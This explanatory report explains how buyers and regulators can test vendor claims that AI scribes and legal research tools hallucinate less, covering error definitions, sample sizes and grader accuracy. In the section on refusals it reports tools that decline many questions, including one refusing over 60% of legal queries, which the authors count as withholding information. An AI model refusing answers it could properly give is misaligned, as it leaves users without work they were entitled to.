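# How hospitals, law firms and regulators can verify vendor claims about reduced AI hallucination

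## Who relies on hallucination claims and what is being measured

A hallucination is AI output that presents as fact something false or something its source does not support. The term applies mostly to language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write by continuing the text they are given. Companies now sell these programs to hospitals for drafting medical notes and summarizing patient records, and to law firms for answering legal questions. Many of these companies advertise that their product hallucinates less than a rival's or less than its own earlier version. Some have made stronger claims, such as the "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" promised by LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American suppliers of legal research (quoted in Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). Hospitals and law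 firms rely partly on such claims when choosing what to buy, and regulators have to decide which claims a company may make.

Hallucination has a partly statistical cause. Models learn patterns, but some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be predicted from any pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only that initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to tune and rank models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. The argument also applies to models that search for documents before answering. It allows for a model that never hallucinates, since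 a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. A vendor's claim to have reduced hallucination is therefore plausible, but on its own it gives a buyer little information.

### What the products do

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes software that converts speech directly into structured documents such as notes and letters. Typically, speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model rewrites the transcript under the headings of a template (history, examination, assessment, plan). The clinician then reads the draft and signs it. A poor recording leaves gaps in the transcript, which the model may fill incorrectly. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes.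 In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe's note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

A chart summariser condenses a patient's record, for example for a nursing handover or a discharge letter. Because the record is text, a checker with enough time can compare the summary with it sentence by sentence, but people can still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) reprint a case in which a doctor wrote that the patient denied edema and the summary reported that she denied leg swelling. They class the leg swelling as a hallucination because edema is fluid swelling anywhere in the body, though many clinicians would accept the wording.

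A legal research assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer with citations to cases, statutes or regulations. Most vendors base their confidence in these products on retrieval-augmented generation, which has two steps. In the retrieval step, the system searches a database for passages that resemble the question, often by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looking for lists that are close together. In the generation step, it gives the question and those passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, because a model that might otherwise invent a realistic-looking year for an obscure case can copy the year from the case's entry.

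The method helps, but textual similarity is a poor guide to legal relevance. A passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong state, or from a decision that a higher court has since overruled. The model can also misread the search results. Magesh and colleagues asked an early version of Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname matched the fictional judge's first name. The link worked, so the citation was free of hallucination in the narrowest sense.

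### Fabrications, misgrounded answers and omissions

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something. In one telephone consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the rash. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court sanctioned lawyers for filing cases and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. One database now lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters.

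A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a correct statement, that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning. Medical notes seldom carry citations, so the nearest equivalent is a fact attributed to the wrong source. One scribe entered a patient's home temperature reading among the vital signs as an observed measurement.

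An omission is a material fact or authority that the output leaves out. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a physician instructed a patient at discharge to stop two drugs, lower the dose of a third and start warfarin, a blood thinner. The discharge instructions that one model generated for the same patient included nothing about medication. In law, the typical omission is a controlling authority, a decision that binds the court.

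Few sources use "hallucination" for exactly the same errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, mean information absent from the input. Kim and colleagues mean any misleading medical content. Magesh and colleagues count an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. They also found that one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any plausible response that is completely false.

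These differences reflect a distinction that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) takes from earlier work, between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. A note from an ordinary consultation can contain one without the other. If a patient misremembers a dose and the AI scribe records what the patient said, the note is faithful but the dose is wrong. If the scribe substitutes the usual dose without flagging the change, the dose may be correct, but it is still a hallucination under the definition that Asgari and colleagues use.

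A hallucination rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition of a hallucination. The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged about 29 sentences. If one sentence in a note of that length is invented, the error rate is roughly 3% if the vendor counts sentences and 100% if it counts notes.

### Legal hallucination as a claim without authority

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue for a wider definition in law, under which a legal AI system hallucinates when it makes a consequential claim without valid authority. A claim has what they call warrant only if the authority behind it exists, supports the proposition, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A tool that cites a dissenting opinion as law fails the last condition.

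The central example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, concerns civil appeals and sets a 30-day limit, but the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private party. A checker who confirms only that the rule exists, or that it contains the words "30 days", will pass the answer. The mistake is both a misgrounding and an omission, because the answer leaves out the exception that makes the cited rule inapplicable.

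Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. The authority may not exist, may not support the claim, may have less legal force than the answer implies, may belong to another jurisdiction, may be out of date, or may not fit the stage of the proceedings. The answer may also accept a false premise in the question, or express confidence where authority is missing or divided. To show that annotators can tell these failures apart, they wrote 18 answers to six questions by hand and labelled 42 claim-authority pairs. Each question got one answer that applied a general rule with a real citation, one that refused or gave only a generic disclaimer, and one that claimed no more than the authority supported. The exercise shows that the labels are usable, but it doesn't measure how often real products fail, because no product wrote the answers. They accept that their case would weaken if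 scoring real products for warrant rarely gave a different verdict from existing tests.

Much law is unsettled, so experts will disagree about the labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz would record the disagreement and mark down any tool that presents a contested point as settled, which seems right. The test also takes much expert time, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions. The definition is wide enough to include most of the mistakes a lawyer can make about authority, so a rate measured by it will generally exceed a vendor's rate for invented citations on the same answers. Still, the wide definition is closer to what a firm needs to know, because a client who acts on a wrong deadline can be harmed even if the rule is real.

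### How one figure can fall while another rises

Vendors can often reduce one kind of error by allowing more of another. An AI scribe that writes more detailed notes is less likely to omit something needed, but it has more chances to state something false. Asgari and colleagues, whose study comes from a vendor, saw this when they varied the instructions given to GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the same 25 primary care transcripts. A new style guide, which included an instruction to be highly detailed, reduced omissions relative to the original instructions and slightly increased hallucinations. Of their two best sets of instructions, the first produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions across the 25 notes, while the second produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. If a company advertised only its hallucination count, the first set would look better despite its ten major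 omissions.

Counts this small could easily reverse on another 25 transcripts, and reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other. One revision of the instructions reduced both, while another, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, increased both.

Refusals distort the figures in a different way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last row of the table below is calculated from the other rows by division.

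| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

Across all questions, the newer model's error rate is about two thirds lower than the older model's. Counting only the questions answered, it is less than a third lower, and the newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. OpenAI counts this as progress because it considers an error worse than an abstention, which is often true in a hospital or a court. But a buyer who sees only the fall from 75% to 26% will expect more correct answers and may not realize that the newer model declines half the questions. Legal products also vary in how often they fail to give a usable answer. In 2024, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, refused or gave no proper citations on more than 60% of the queries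 that Magesh and colleagues put to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz treat blanket refusal as a failure because it withholds information that the tool could properly have given.

### What each party can do

A hospital or law firm can test a product on its own cases, bargain over terms, and reject all or part of it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for several hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes generated an average body temperature found nowhere in the patient's record. The developers tightened the model's instructions and had nurses confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, which the system now displays straight from the record, and kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports.

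Large public buyers can set entry requirements for suppliers. For its national registry of scribe suppliers, NHS England asked for class 1 medical device accreditation, a current assessment against the health service's criteria for digital technology, and evidence of benefit, such as case studies or reports. Suppliers certify themselves for this registry. Each NHS organisation remains responsible for safe deployment, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*.

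Regulators have stronger tools, at least for products within their remit. They can demand records from a vendor, restrict its claims, and require testing as a condition of sale. In law, though, most of the rules so far bind the user rather than the vendor. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidance that apply in New York's courts, where a lawyer's signature may certify careful review of an AI-assisted filing. Under the same guidance, legal aid providers should establish their own error rates and courts should "look for or conduct" their own testing. Williams objects that this leaves measurement to the people least equipped to do it, each using a different method and a small sample.

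Buyers and regulators usually cannot inspect the model or the vendor's test data, so the vendor has the best data and also the most to gain from a flattering figure. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to its Westlaw research tool, and granted access only after they had released their first results. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three AI scribes they audited, so they dated their findings instead. They also report that none of the vendor evaluations they reviewed published its full method.

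### How often, how severe, how likely to be caught

Engineers who analyse failures assess how often each one happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams takes this scheme from risk analysis, citing the international standard IEC 60812, and observes that existing studies of legal AI measure frequency but not severity or detection. Advertised reductions in hallucination usually concern frequency too.

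The frequency of errors alone can mislead, because it doesn't show how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose an AI scribe makes ten errors in every hundred notes and clinicians catch nine of them. A new version makes only four, but in more convincing prose, and clinicians catch two. The vendor has cut errors by 60%, but the number that reach patients' records has doubled from one to two per hundred notes.

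Severity varies just as widely. In a chest-pain consultation, one AI scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy when the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An invented start date for a cough will rarely matter. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of hallucinated sentences as major, compared with 17% of omissions.

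Some errors are easier to detect than others. One scribe entered a home temperature as a vital sign of 13.7°C, which any clinician should notice, but the aspirin allergy looks like any other allergy entry. Kim and colleagues point out that medical errors tend to use correct terminology and apparently coherent logic, so finding them takes an expert. A misgrounded citation is harder to catch than an invented one because the reader has to open the source and understand it. Omissions are the hardest to catch because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the work that the tool was meant to save.

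The evidence is uneven. Vendors' own figures are easy to find but hard to check, and they mostly measure how often hallucinations occur. Independent tests of legal products and audits in hospitals are not scored by the vendor, but each covers only a few versions at one date. Experiments on human reviewers provide direct evidence about whether people detect errors. Clinical laboratories, device makers and litigants using document review software all had to prove that their tools worked before language models arrived, and their methods offer precedents, some closer than others. A certificate is as reliable as the inspection behind it, which may have covered only paperwork. A buyer's own test uses the right product on the right cases, but usually includes fewer cases than the buyer would like.

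## What vendors' own figures show

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, had made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in internal tests, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). This is more careful than most advertising because it specifies both versions, the unit counted (claims) and the kind of prompt. But a hospital can't tell from this how many errors to expect, because 52.5% fewer could mean a fall from 40% of claims to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

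### The parts of a claim

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of items checked. A claimed reduction compares two such rates, and the vendor usually decides what counts as an error and which items are checked for each.

Anyone measuring a hallucination rate first has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, and the AI-generated note mentions diabetes, which neither of them mentioned. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from the ambient scribe vendor Abridge, treats this as a reasonable inference. The doctors who marked notes for Asgari and colleagues were sometimes stricter. One of them labelled an assessment of a patient's cough as a hallucination while commenting that it was "not explicitly mentioned but accurate".

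Vendors also differ in how severe an error must be to count as major. Abridge calls an error "major" only if it would probably harm care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm, and it has a moderate level for lesser risks. Tortus AI, the company behind the study by Asgari and colleagues, calls an error major if it could change diagnosis or management, so it would report as major some errors that Abridge would class as moderate.

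A vendor may compare its product with an older version, a rival, a general-purpose model or a human, and a weak comparator makes any product look good. A figure for last year's release may not hold for this year's. The vendor may have used the test cases while tuning the product. Employees, paid outsiders or an automated system may grade the answers. Refusals can lower the error rate without adding correct answers, as they did in OpenAI's SimpleQA figures.

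### Relative and absolute reductions

An absolute reduction is the size of the fall, and a relative reduction is that fall divided by the starting rate. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues revised the instructions for an AI scribe and reduced hallucinations by 25%. The count fell from four to three across 25 notes, an absolute reduction of one. The same revisions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero, an average of more than two per note. The paper gives the counts beside the percentages, so readers can see that the second improvement was far larger. They could not tell this from an advertisement that gave only "25% fewer hallucinations", nor could they tell that the 25% was a single hallucination.

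### From wrong facts to wrong documents

A vendor can truthfully advertise a 1% error rate for a chart summariser even if nearly half of its summaries contain an error. Suppose that each summary holds 60 facts and that 1% of all the facts are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 60 facts in a summary are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of summaries contain at least one error.

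The same calculation gives the share of documents with at least one error for other rates and lengths:

| Facts that are wrong | 10 facts per document | 30 facts | 60 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |

Halving the error rate per fact from 1% to 0.5% reduces the share of 60-fact summaries with at least one error from 45% to 26%, a drop of less than half. A vendor that wants to report the larger improvement will therefore use the error rate per fact.

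Errors are rarely independent. A muddled record can produce several errors in one summary, while the next summary has none. If each summary contains 60 facts and 1% of facts are wrong, the average is 0.6 errors per summary. If every flawed summary held three errors, only 20% of summaries would be flawed. The share could be anywhere from 1%, if every fact in the flawed summaries is wrong, to 60%, if no summary has more than one error. A buyer who wants the rate per document should therefore ask the vendor to count the documents that contain errors.

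OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for some of its models. AIgazine, summarizing the company's technical report on GPT-5.2 Thinking, gives these figures, which come from an automated grader with web access:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The newest of the three models made 47% fewer errors than GPT-5.1 when counted by claim and 34% fewer when counted by response. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%. All four percentages are correct and come from the same test, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, so comparing the newest model with its immediate predecessor makes the improvement look larger.

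### The fullest published study

Tortus has published an account of its own testing that is unusually full for a vendor of AI scribes. Asgari and colleagues took 25 transcripts from a public set of mock consultations and generated 450 notes from them in 18 runs. They recruited 50 doctors to mark the notes. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and marked anything unsupported as a hallucination, then went through the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence that the note had left out. Software showed them the closest matching passages in the other document, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors had to complete a questionnaire on the method correctly before taking part, and they earned £5 a note.

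Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The omission rate makes omissions look rarer than they are, because it counts every transcript sentence, including the many greetings and half-finished remarks that no note should contain. The average note had 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but there were 286 major omissions in total and only 84 major hallucinations.

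The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, so it isn't the error rate of any one product. The pool appears to include a run in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another in which the model tried to repair a deliberately bad note. One failed experiment contributed 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best runs contributed three.

In the failed experiment, the model listed facts before writing the note. Compared with an earlier run that wrote the note directly, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. A more successful revision gave the model a more detailed template, told it to record important negative findings such as the absence of fever, and had it write "unknown" when a problem's status was unclear. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Because several instructions changed together, the comparison can't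 show which helped.

Tortus can truthfully call the first of those falls a 75% reduction in major hallucinations. In the study's 2024 preprint, Asgari and colleagues added that minor hallucinations had risen from five to seven, but this remark does not appear in the text of the published version. The total number of hallucinations, major and minor, fell from nine to eight, or 11%.

The study reports an experiment that went badly, which marketing seldom does. It also uses public transcripts, names the exact model and prints the instructions, so another team could generate the notes again and have its own doctors mark them. Such outside checks are uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested on data from institutions or populations not involved in development. The checklist also gives a range of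 1.47% to 61.6% for reported hallucination rates.

All the study's authors worked for Tortus, and the company's own senior clinicians had the final say on each label. The article doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, or whether they knew which set of instructions had produced a note. The researchers used the results of each run to guide the next, mostly on the same 25 consultations, so the instructions that performed best may suit those consultations better than new ones. One run used a second public dataset, but the article's text gives no separate result for it. Because the model started from finished transcripts, the study doesn't test whether the scribe transcribes consultations accurately.

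Asgari and colleagues suggest that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of clinicians, but their evidence does not fully support this. They cite an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own test with clinicians, the human notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

TORTUS's marketing goes further than the study. A company brochure refers to 450 simulated consultations, but the study used 450 notes and far fewer consultations. *CREOLA*, the company's web page about the research, calls TORTUS the safest large-scale supplier on the market, although the study tested no other supplier. The page also says that newer models probably make fewer errors than the GPT-4 version in the study. That is plausible, but a buyer would need a new test to know the current product's error rate.

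### Three claims with less behind them

Abridge's figure measures the share of errors its system catches, not how many remain. Before the clinician sees a draft, a model trained on more than 50,000 examples checks whether the conversation supports each claim in it. A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. For example, if a patient says Prozac and then changes this to Lexapro, the system should replace Prozac in the draft. Abridge reports that its technology caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024.

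GPT-4o therefore missed 18% of the hallucinations and Abridge's system missed 3%, so the white paper is right that GPT-4o missed six times as many. The company's announcement, Abridge's *Breakthrough in AI Science* (2025), changed this to "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations". On the published figures, Abridge's system is about 1.2 times as likely to find a hallucination, and neither figure measures fixing.

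Abridge doesn't give its detector's rate of false alarms, and the catch rate means little without it, because a detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of hallucinations. Suppose 1% of claims in the drafts are unsupported, and the detector also flags 5% of the supported ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it would flag 97 of the 100 unsupported claims and 495 of the 9,900 supported ones. If the second system wrongly acted on a tenth of those false alarms, it would alter or delete about 50 supported claims.

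A hospital would also need to know how many unsupported claims remain in the notes that clinicians receive, and how many omissions the deletions cause. Abridge created some of the benchmark's errors by modifying realistic claims, and those errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones its scribe makes.

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, combines hallucinations with other faults in a single score. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) presents a public version of the company's internal test set for complex legal tasks. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024), an answer earns points for meeting the requirements of the task and loses points for errors such as hallucinations. On sourcing, Harvey's system scored 68%, GPT-4o 24% and Claude 3.5 8%. A combined score can hide the errors a firm cares about most. An answer that earns nine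 points out of ten and loses two for an invented case gets the same score as one that earns seven and invents nothing.

Harvey published a separate hallucination benchmark in October 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the company "remarkably transparent" about its hallucination rate, and found little evidence that Harvey had ever promised output free of hallucinations. To use the rate, a firm would need to know whether it is a share of statements or of answers, whether citing a real source that doesn't support the claim counts as a hallucination, who marked the answers, and whether the rival models could search the same legal sources as Harvey. A lead over GPT-4o in 2024 is also poor evidence of a lead over current models. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores on its benchmark rose from 60% for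 the 2024 generation to 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

The third claim concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model that other companies can build products on. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's hallucination rate for the model fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 66% and an absolute reduction of eight percentage points. Because both rates are available, this claim is more informative than the one for GPT-5.5 Instant. A buyer would still need to ask what the 4.2% is a percentage of, which questions OpenAI used, whether the model could search the web, how refusals were counted, and who or what graded the answers.

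Even with full answers, the figure would describe the model, not the scribe or legal research assistant built on it, which adds its own instructions, templates and search. In the Tortus study, GPT-4 produced from three to 54 hallucinations per 25 notes, depending on what the company asked it to do. A vendor that advertises the underlying model's improvement as its own should be able to show that its product improved too.

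### What vendors can test that outsiders cannot

Vendors have a good case for doing much of this testing themselves, partly because they hold the most data. In *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, Oberst, Liang and Lipton write that clinicians edit and verify Abridge's draft notes before signing them. A vendor that receives such edits can look for errors in far more notes than any outside study has examined. Vendors also know what a useful answer looks like in their field. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) describes the company's testing program for its legal assistant CoCounsel and argues that universal benchmarks are hard to establish in a field as diverse as law.

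Vendors can also test often, and before release. If each reviewer received £5 per note, marking all 450 Tortus notes twice cost about £4,500, not counting the senior clinicians' time. The company learned that extracting facts first multiplied hallucinations sixfold, and could drop the idea before it reached a patient. An outsider would have encountered the change only after release, and might not have known about it. Tortus could also hold the model, its settings and the transcripts constant, so a large difference between two runs probably came from the revision. A hospital that tests a product twice, a few months apart, usually can't hold all three constant.

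Vendors' internal tests can give good grounds for believing that a new version improves on the old one, provided that the vendor discloses the counts for omissions as well as hallucinations. They are weaker evidence of how many errors a particular hospital or law firm will see. If the same doctors review both versions of an AI scribe and are a little too lenient with each, the comparison between versions may still be sound, but both error rates will be too low.

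## How many outputs must be checked, and by whom

If a product hallucinates in 3% of its notes, about one in twenty samples of 100 notes will contain no hallucinations. A hospital that checks 100 notes and finds nothing wrong can therefore conclude only that the product's error rate is probably below 3%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of outputs checked and the accuracy of whoever checks them.

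### When a test finds no errors

If a share p of a product's outputs contain an error, and errors are independent, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the result less likely than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 therefore gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean test, which is close to 3/n for samples above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for the keyhole operations then becoming popular. Drug regulators require it when a trial records no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

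| Checks, all without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

A vendor that advertises fewer than 1 error in 100,000 outputs needs about 300,000 checks without a single error to support the claim. If the checks turn up one error, the total needed rises to about 470,000. Ontario's test of AI scribes used only two recordings. A scribe that made errors on 78% of recordings would still make no errors on two recordings about one time in twenty.

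The rule assumes that the outputs are a random sample of the tool's real work and that the checker finds every error. If the checker notices only half the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

Vendors more often claim a reduction than a limit, and a reduction is harder to prove because chance affects both measured error rates. Suppose the old version makes an error in 10% of outputs and the new one in 5%. By the standard calculation, a buyer would need to check about 435 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the versions are equally good. A slightly simpler formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives 432.

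| Fall in the error rate | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |

A test's ability to detect an improvement depends on how many errors it finds. In each row where the error rate halves, the sample is large enough to contain 40 to 47 errors from the old version and about half as many from the new one. When errors are rare, finding that many requires checking thousands of outputs. A test with only 25 outputs per version would miss even a fall in the error rate from 50% to 20% about four times in ten.

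Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number needed. Some consultations are hard for any scribe, for example because the recording is poor, and if the old version gets more of them, the new version will look better than it is. With shared cases, the comparison depends only on those where one version makes an error and the other doesn't. If both versions make errors on 4% of cases, only the old one on 6% and only the new one on 1%, the error rates are still 10% and 5%, but the buyer needs only about 210 cases, each run through both versions. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, pairing would save nothing, and the buyer would need about 430 cases. Wang (2025) showed that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

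A language model may also give different outputs for the same input. Miller suggests running each case several times and averaging the scores, which means someone has to grade more outputs. In one of Miller's examples, two runs per case reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs in that example reduces it by more than two thirds, because the cases still differ from each other.

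A vendor that makes enough comparisons will find a favorable one by luck. If it compares two equally good versions on 20 unrelated measures, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that adjusts for this by testing every comparison, including those a user might want to leave out. A buyer can ask how many measures the vendor tried.

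### Why facts from one document count for less

A vendor that checks 60 facts in each of 100 summaries has 6,000 results. But errors cluster in certain documents, so the sixtieth fact from one summary usually adds less information than the first fact from another.

The standard correction divides the number of facts by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per document and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between documents rather than within them. Every fact counts in full when ρ is 0, and each document counts as a single observation when ρ is 1. Medical researchers use the same formula when they assign treatments to whole clinics rather than to individual patients, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains. With 60 facts per summary and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.95, so the vendor's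 6,000 facts carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

Checking the same number of facts across more summaries gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. If the vendor checked 10 facts in each of 600 summaries, the design effect would fall to 1.45, and the 6,000 facts would give about as much precision as 4,100 independent ones. But checking only some of the facts in each summary can't show what share of summaries contain an error.

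Ignoring clustering can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times what the usual formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation software to be 40% to 60% too small.

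A test with no errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so it is safer to count documents than facts. If all 100 summaries are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of summaries that contain an error. Applying the rule to the 6,000 facts in those summaries would give an upper bound of 0.05% of facts, which is justified only if each flawed summary contains a single error. Notes by the same doctor or from the same template can also share errors, so 100 notes from two doctors are weaker evidence than 100 notes from fifty doctors.

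### The grader as a measuring instrument

Someone or something has to decide which outputs contain errors. Many developers now use an automated grader, usually a second language model, and report the share of outputs that it flags as the error rate. But a grader has an error rate of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct items it leaves unflagged. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

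flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test has the same effect on estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

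Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs and catches 90% of real errors. The table shows how much the estimated error rate depends on the grader's specificity, which is the share of correct outputs it leaves unflagged.

| | Specificity 97% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Real errors among them | 931 | 225 |
| False alarms among them | 269 | 975 |
| Real errors in all 10,000 outputs | 1,034 | 250 |
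| True error rate | 10.3% | 2.5% |

When errors are rare, a grader that wrongly flags even a small share of correct outputs can raise more false alarms than there are real errors. If specificity were below 88%, the formula would give a negative error rate, a sign that the grader's measured accuracy does not hold for these outputs. The same correction applies to any rate from an automated detector, including the rate in an audit of seven hospitals.

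To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, experts have to grade some outputs themselves. They must include outputs that the grader passed, because the errors it missed are found only there. Litigants sample the documents their review software discarded for the same reason. The estimates have a margin of error too. If the experts grade 100 real errors and 100 correct outputs, the 10.3% in the table could be anything from about 7% to 14%, and the 2.5% anything from zero to about 10%, even if the grader then marks an unlimited number of outputs. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so when errors are rare the experts should spend most of their time on correct outputs. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for dividing the work.

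The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the outputs the experts marked as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. On a hand-checked set, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, even though the hand-checked set had no pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

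Comparisons between versions depend especially heavily on the assumption that the grader is equally accurate on both. Suppose two versions of a scribe both make errors in 10% of notes, but the new one writes more convincingly, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. With a specificity of 97%, the grader flags 11.7% of the old version's notes and 8.7% of the new version's, an apparent reduction of about a quarter. If the vendor corrects both figures using the sensitivity measured on the old version, it gets 10% and 6.6%. The correction increases the apparent reduction to about a third, although the true error rate has not changed.

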